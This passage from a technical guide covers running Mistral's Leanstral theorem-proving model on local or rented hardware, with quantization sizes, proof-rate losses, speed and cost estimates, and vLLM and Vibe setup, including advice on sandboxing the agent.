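| 1.5 | sahilchachra | About 4.5 | About 71 GB, judging by the parent model | Single large GPU |
| 1.5 | SEBK4C | About 3.2 | 47 GB | PC with two 24 GB GPUs and 91 GB of ordinary memory |

The sizes for the Mac versions are calculated from the average bits per weight. The sizes given in mvid's *Leanstral-2603 MLX 5-bit* (78 GB) and *Leanstral-2603 MLX 3-bit* (50 GB) are evidently in binary gigabytes.

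On Macs, the cache is the larger problem. The program that runs mvid's files expands the compressed attention, so the cache for a 200,000-token context would need 118 GB on top of the 68 GB for the weights. For long contexts, mvid recommends the GGUF file format with llama.cpp or LM Studio, which keep the cache compressed. Leanstral's agent work mostly involves long contexts, so GGUF is probably the better starting point for a Mac user.

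### How many proofs compression loses

Only one published test seems to have measured how compression affects Leanstral's ability to prove theorems. In *LEANSTRAL-WHITEDWARF*, SEBK4C compressed version 1.5 to 47 GB and gave the compressed model and the 8-bit original four attempts each at every one of 120 miniF2F problems. Lean checked the proofs.

| Measure | 8-bit original | Compressed to about 3.2 bits |
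|---|---|---|
| miniF2F problems solved | 38 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| PutnamBench problems solved | 1 of 60 | 0 of the 10 scored |
| Same most likely next token as the original | 100% | 78.9% |

The compressed model solved about a quarter fewer miniF2F problems, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. With only 120 problems, that difference has a standard error of nearly 6 points if the two results are treated as independent samples, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. The file is also an early version from an unfinished project. According to SEBK4C, a better version will probably need 51 to 55 GB.

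The original model's score of 38 out of 120 is far below the perfect score that Mistral reported for version 1.5, so SEBK4C must have given the model much less computing power or fewer chances to correct itself. In a full agent session, a weaker model could correct some of its mistakes by reading Lean's errors and trying again, but it could also lose track of its task more often as the session went on. Nobody seems to have tested either effect, or measured the loss in quality at 4 or 5 bits, which most users would choose. In the notes to the 3-bit March version, mvid warns of some loss in quality but gives no figure.

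SEBK4C also found that ordinary conversation is a poor test of a compressed Leanstral. Each expert contains three blocks of weights. SEBK4C could reduce two of them to about 2 bits per weight, but the third needed 6 bits in some layers and 4 in the rest. Without 6 bits in those layers, the model still wrote coherent English but produced invalid numbers instead of an answer when it read real Lean code. It helps to try a few Lean proofs on a new compressed version before using it.

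### Speed on a desk

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can read its memory, usually limits how fast a model writes. As Willison explains in an account of tests on two desktop machines, reading the input takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the output takes less arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. The program has to read the active weights once for every token, which gives an upper limit:

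$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{bandwidth}}{\text{size of the active weights}}$$

Having only 6.5 billion active parameters helps with speed. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 3.7 GB. The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from NVIDIA with 128 GB of memory, can read 273 GB per second, so its limit is about 75 tokens per second. If all 119 billion parameters were active, the limit would be about 4. Apple's M3 Ultra, at 819 GB per second, could in theory reach about 220, but mvid gives no measured speeds.

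When the March Leanstral came out, a DGX Spark owner noted in *New MoE, perfect fit for DGX Spark?* that the uncompressed model needed two Sparks and a special build of vLLM. Nobody there reported a speed, but several owners have measured the parent model's speed at 4 bits. Leanstral should run at about the same speed because it has the same architecture.

| Machine and model | Set-up | Tokens per second |
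|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, Small 4 | SGLang, one request | 23 to 28 |
| DGX Spark, Small 4 | vLLM 0.21, one request | 29 |
| DGX Spark, Small 4 | vLLM, one request with 2,000 tokens of input | 33 |
| DGX Spark, Small 4 | The same, with 60,000 tokens of input | 18 |
| DGX Spark, Small 4 | vLLM, ten requests at once | 100 in total |
| Two RTX 4090 GPUs, Leanstral 1.5 | llama.cpp, with the experts in ordinary memory | 33 |

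The last row describes SEBK4C's set-up, in which the two gaming GPUs hold attention and the other shared parts of the model, while the experts from the 47 GB file stay in main memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory.

The third, fourth and fifth rows come from *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* (2026). The user who started that discussion could run the model only with compressed attention switched off. A context of 65,536 tokens then needed about 36 binary gigabytes of cache, as the formula for the expanded form predicts, but only 23 were free, so the user had to settle for 40,000 tokens. A newer build of vLLM soon fixed the problem without changing the speed much. In a later post in the same discussion, the averages were 27.7 tokens per second with compressed attention off and 28.0 with it on.

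At 30 tokens per second, a machine generates about 108,000 tokens an hour. The AVL run used 2.7 million tokens, which would take 25 hours if the model had generated them all. One PutnamBench attempt at Mistral's largest budget, 4 million tokens, would take 37 hours, and eight attempts run one after another would take 12 days. Running the eight side by side would take about four days if the machine kept up 100 tokens per second in total. Long contexts would lengthen all of these times. A Spark is reasonable for single lemmas and overnight jobs, but a poor way to reproduce Mistral's benchmark results.

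### Setting up the server and Vibe

For version 1.5 on four GPUs, the user installs vLLM and starts the server:

```bash
vllm serve mistralai/Leanstral-1.5-119B-A6B \
  --tensor-parallel-size 4 \
  --max-model-len 200000 \
  --reasoning-parser mistral \
  --enable-auto-tool-choice \
  --tool-call-parser mistral \
  --attention-backend FLASH_ATTN_MLA
```

The first option splits every layer across the four cards, so a user with two cards changes the 4 to 2. The second sets the context limit. The next three separate the model's reasoning and tool calls from its ordinary text. Without the tool options, Vibe would have no tool calls to carry out. The last option selects a fast program for the compressed attention. That program doesn't run on every GPU; Spark owners, for example, had to use Triton instead.

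Next, Vibe needs to know where the server is. The user creates a file called `lean.toml` in the folder `~/.vibe/agents`. Mistral AI provides a template, and these are its most important settings:

| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `system_prompt_id` | `lean` | Loads Vibe's instructions for Lean |
| `api_base` | The server's address, with port 8000 and the path `/v1` | Sends requests to the user's own server |
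| `name`, under the model | `mistralai/Leanstral-1.5-119B-A6B` | Must match the name of the model on the server |
| `thinking` | `high` | Turns the model's reasoning on |
| `temperature` | 1.0 | Sets how much the model varies its answers |
| `auto_compact_threshold` | 168,000 | Starts a compaction after this many tokens |
| `default_timeout`, under `tools.bash` | 1,200 | Gives each shell command 20 minutes |

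Anyone who lowers the server's context limit has to lower the compaction threshold too. With a limit of 65,536 tokens and the threshold still at 168,000, the server would reject a long request before Vibe shortened the history. Keeping Mistral's margin of 32,000 tokens would put the threshold at about 33,000. That is a small window for an agent, which would spend much of its time recovering details lost in the summaries.

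Vibe should run inside the Lean project's folder. The user restarts it and presses Shift+Tab until the Lean agent appears. The README for the optional lean-lsp-mcp explains how to add it to Vibe. A small proof with a `sorry` to fill, such as `factorial_pos`, is a good first test of whether tool calls work. Mistral suggests the PrimeNumberTheoremAnd project for a more realistic trial.

The template contains no key for the server. If the server's port is open to a network, anyone on that network may be able to use the GPUs, so the user should block outside access or require a key.

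### Memory and disk for Lean

A Lean project that uses Mathlib should have perhaps 10 to 20 GB of free disk space for compiled files and downloads. The command `lake exe cache get` downloads Mathlib already compiled, which saves hours of building. The weights of Leanstral 1.5 take another 119 GB on the server's disk.

A sensible starting point is 16 GB of memory and four processor cores per agent. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) set this limit in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* for agents that proved 60 statements from research papers on numerical methods. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the model, all 360 attempts succeeded. By the same standard, eight agents running at once would need 128 GB and 32 cores, plus whatever the model uses.

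This matters most on machines where the model and Lean share memory. A Mac with 96 GB can load the 5-bit March version, but that leaves about 20 GB for the operating system, the cache and Lean. A DGX Spark with 4-bit weights has enough memory for one agent. Vibe reaches the model over a network connection, so the simplest solution is often to run Vibe and Lean on a second computer.

### Letting the agent work unsupervised

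Confirming each command during a 25-hour run on a slow local model is tedious, so users may be tempted to turn on Vibe's `--yolo` option, which skips confirmation. The agent can then run any shell command that the user's account allows. It could delete files outside the project, overwrite uncommitted work, or upload confidential code. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this, because Vibe executes commands on the user's machine wherever the model is hosted.

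Running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project, and no passwords or keys, limits the damage. Unlike the sandbox for checking a finished proof, this one needs a network connection to the model's server, but the user can block all other connections.

### What rented GPUs cost

Renting four GPUs costs about $8 an hour, or $5,760 for a month of continuous use. This assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is roughly the rate that MiniMax's figures for its training run imply, though prices vary.

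The cost per token depends on how busy the GPUs are. Mistral gives no speed for its recommended set-up, so the table shows several possibilities. The speeds are totals for all the sessions running at once:

| Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | Cost of 2.7 million tokens, as in the AVL run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $22.22 | $60 |
| 500 | $4.44 | $12 |
| 1,000 | $2.22 | $6 |
| 3,000 | $0.74 | $2 |

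Someone renting GPUs would have to generate 2,500 to 3,700 tokens per second continuously to match the $0.60 and $0.90 per million output tokens that Klingner and colleagues found for two open models of about this size. A single user working on one proof will generate far fewer, and must also pay for the GPUs while Lean is checking a file. Renting makes more sense for someone who saves up several hundred lemmas, runs them in parallel for a day and then returns the machines.

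The same 2.7 million tokens would have been free on the endpoint that Mistral AI used to offer, but users could not opt out of data collection, and Mistral reserves the right to remove a Labs model with one month's notice. Mistral's instructions for the weights still advise people to use its API if their own server gives worse results, but this has not been an option for Leanstral since September. Renting GPUs avoids Mistral's data terms, but only running the model on one's own hardware keeps the code off another company's machines.

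Fountoulakis and colleagues, who are building a large Lean library of numerical mathematics, spent about $1,300 on one 13-hour run through a commercial API. At that rate, a month of continuous use would cost around $70,000, so they plan to host two smaller open models themselves, one to prepare statements and one to prove them. They mention Leanstral as an example of an open model for such work, but they have not reported using it, and their self-hosted workflow has not yet formalised anything.

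For a first experiment, they used another open model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, through the service OpenRouter. It formalised most of eleven textbook pages in 3 hours and 50 minutes of working time, for $4.24. Renting four GPUs for that long would have cost about $31. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the same pages for an estimated $26.68, with more help and a different procedure. So for a user whose code isn't confidential, a hosted general model may be cheaper than renting a server for Leanstral, unless that server is busy with many tasks.

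In the experiment, DeepSeek's two runs read 392 million tokens and wrote 0.66 million. About 97% of the input was text that the server had already processed and could take from its cache. At the speeds that DGX Spark owners measured for short contexts, writing the output would take about six hours, and processing the new input would take a little over one hour. If the server had to process the whole history again at every step, processing the input would take 42 hours.
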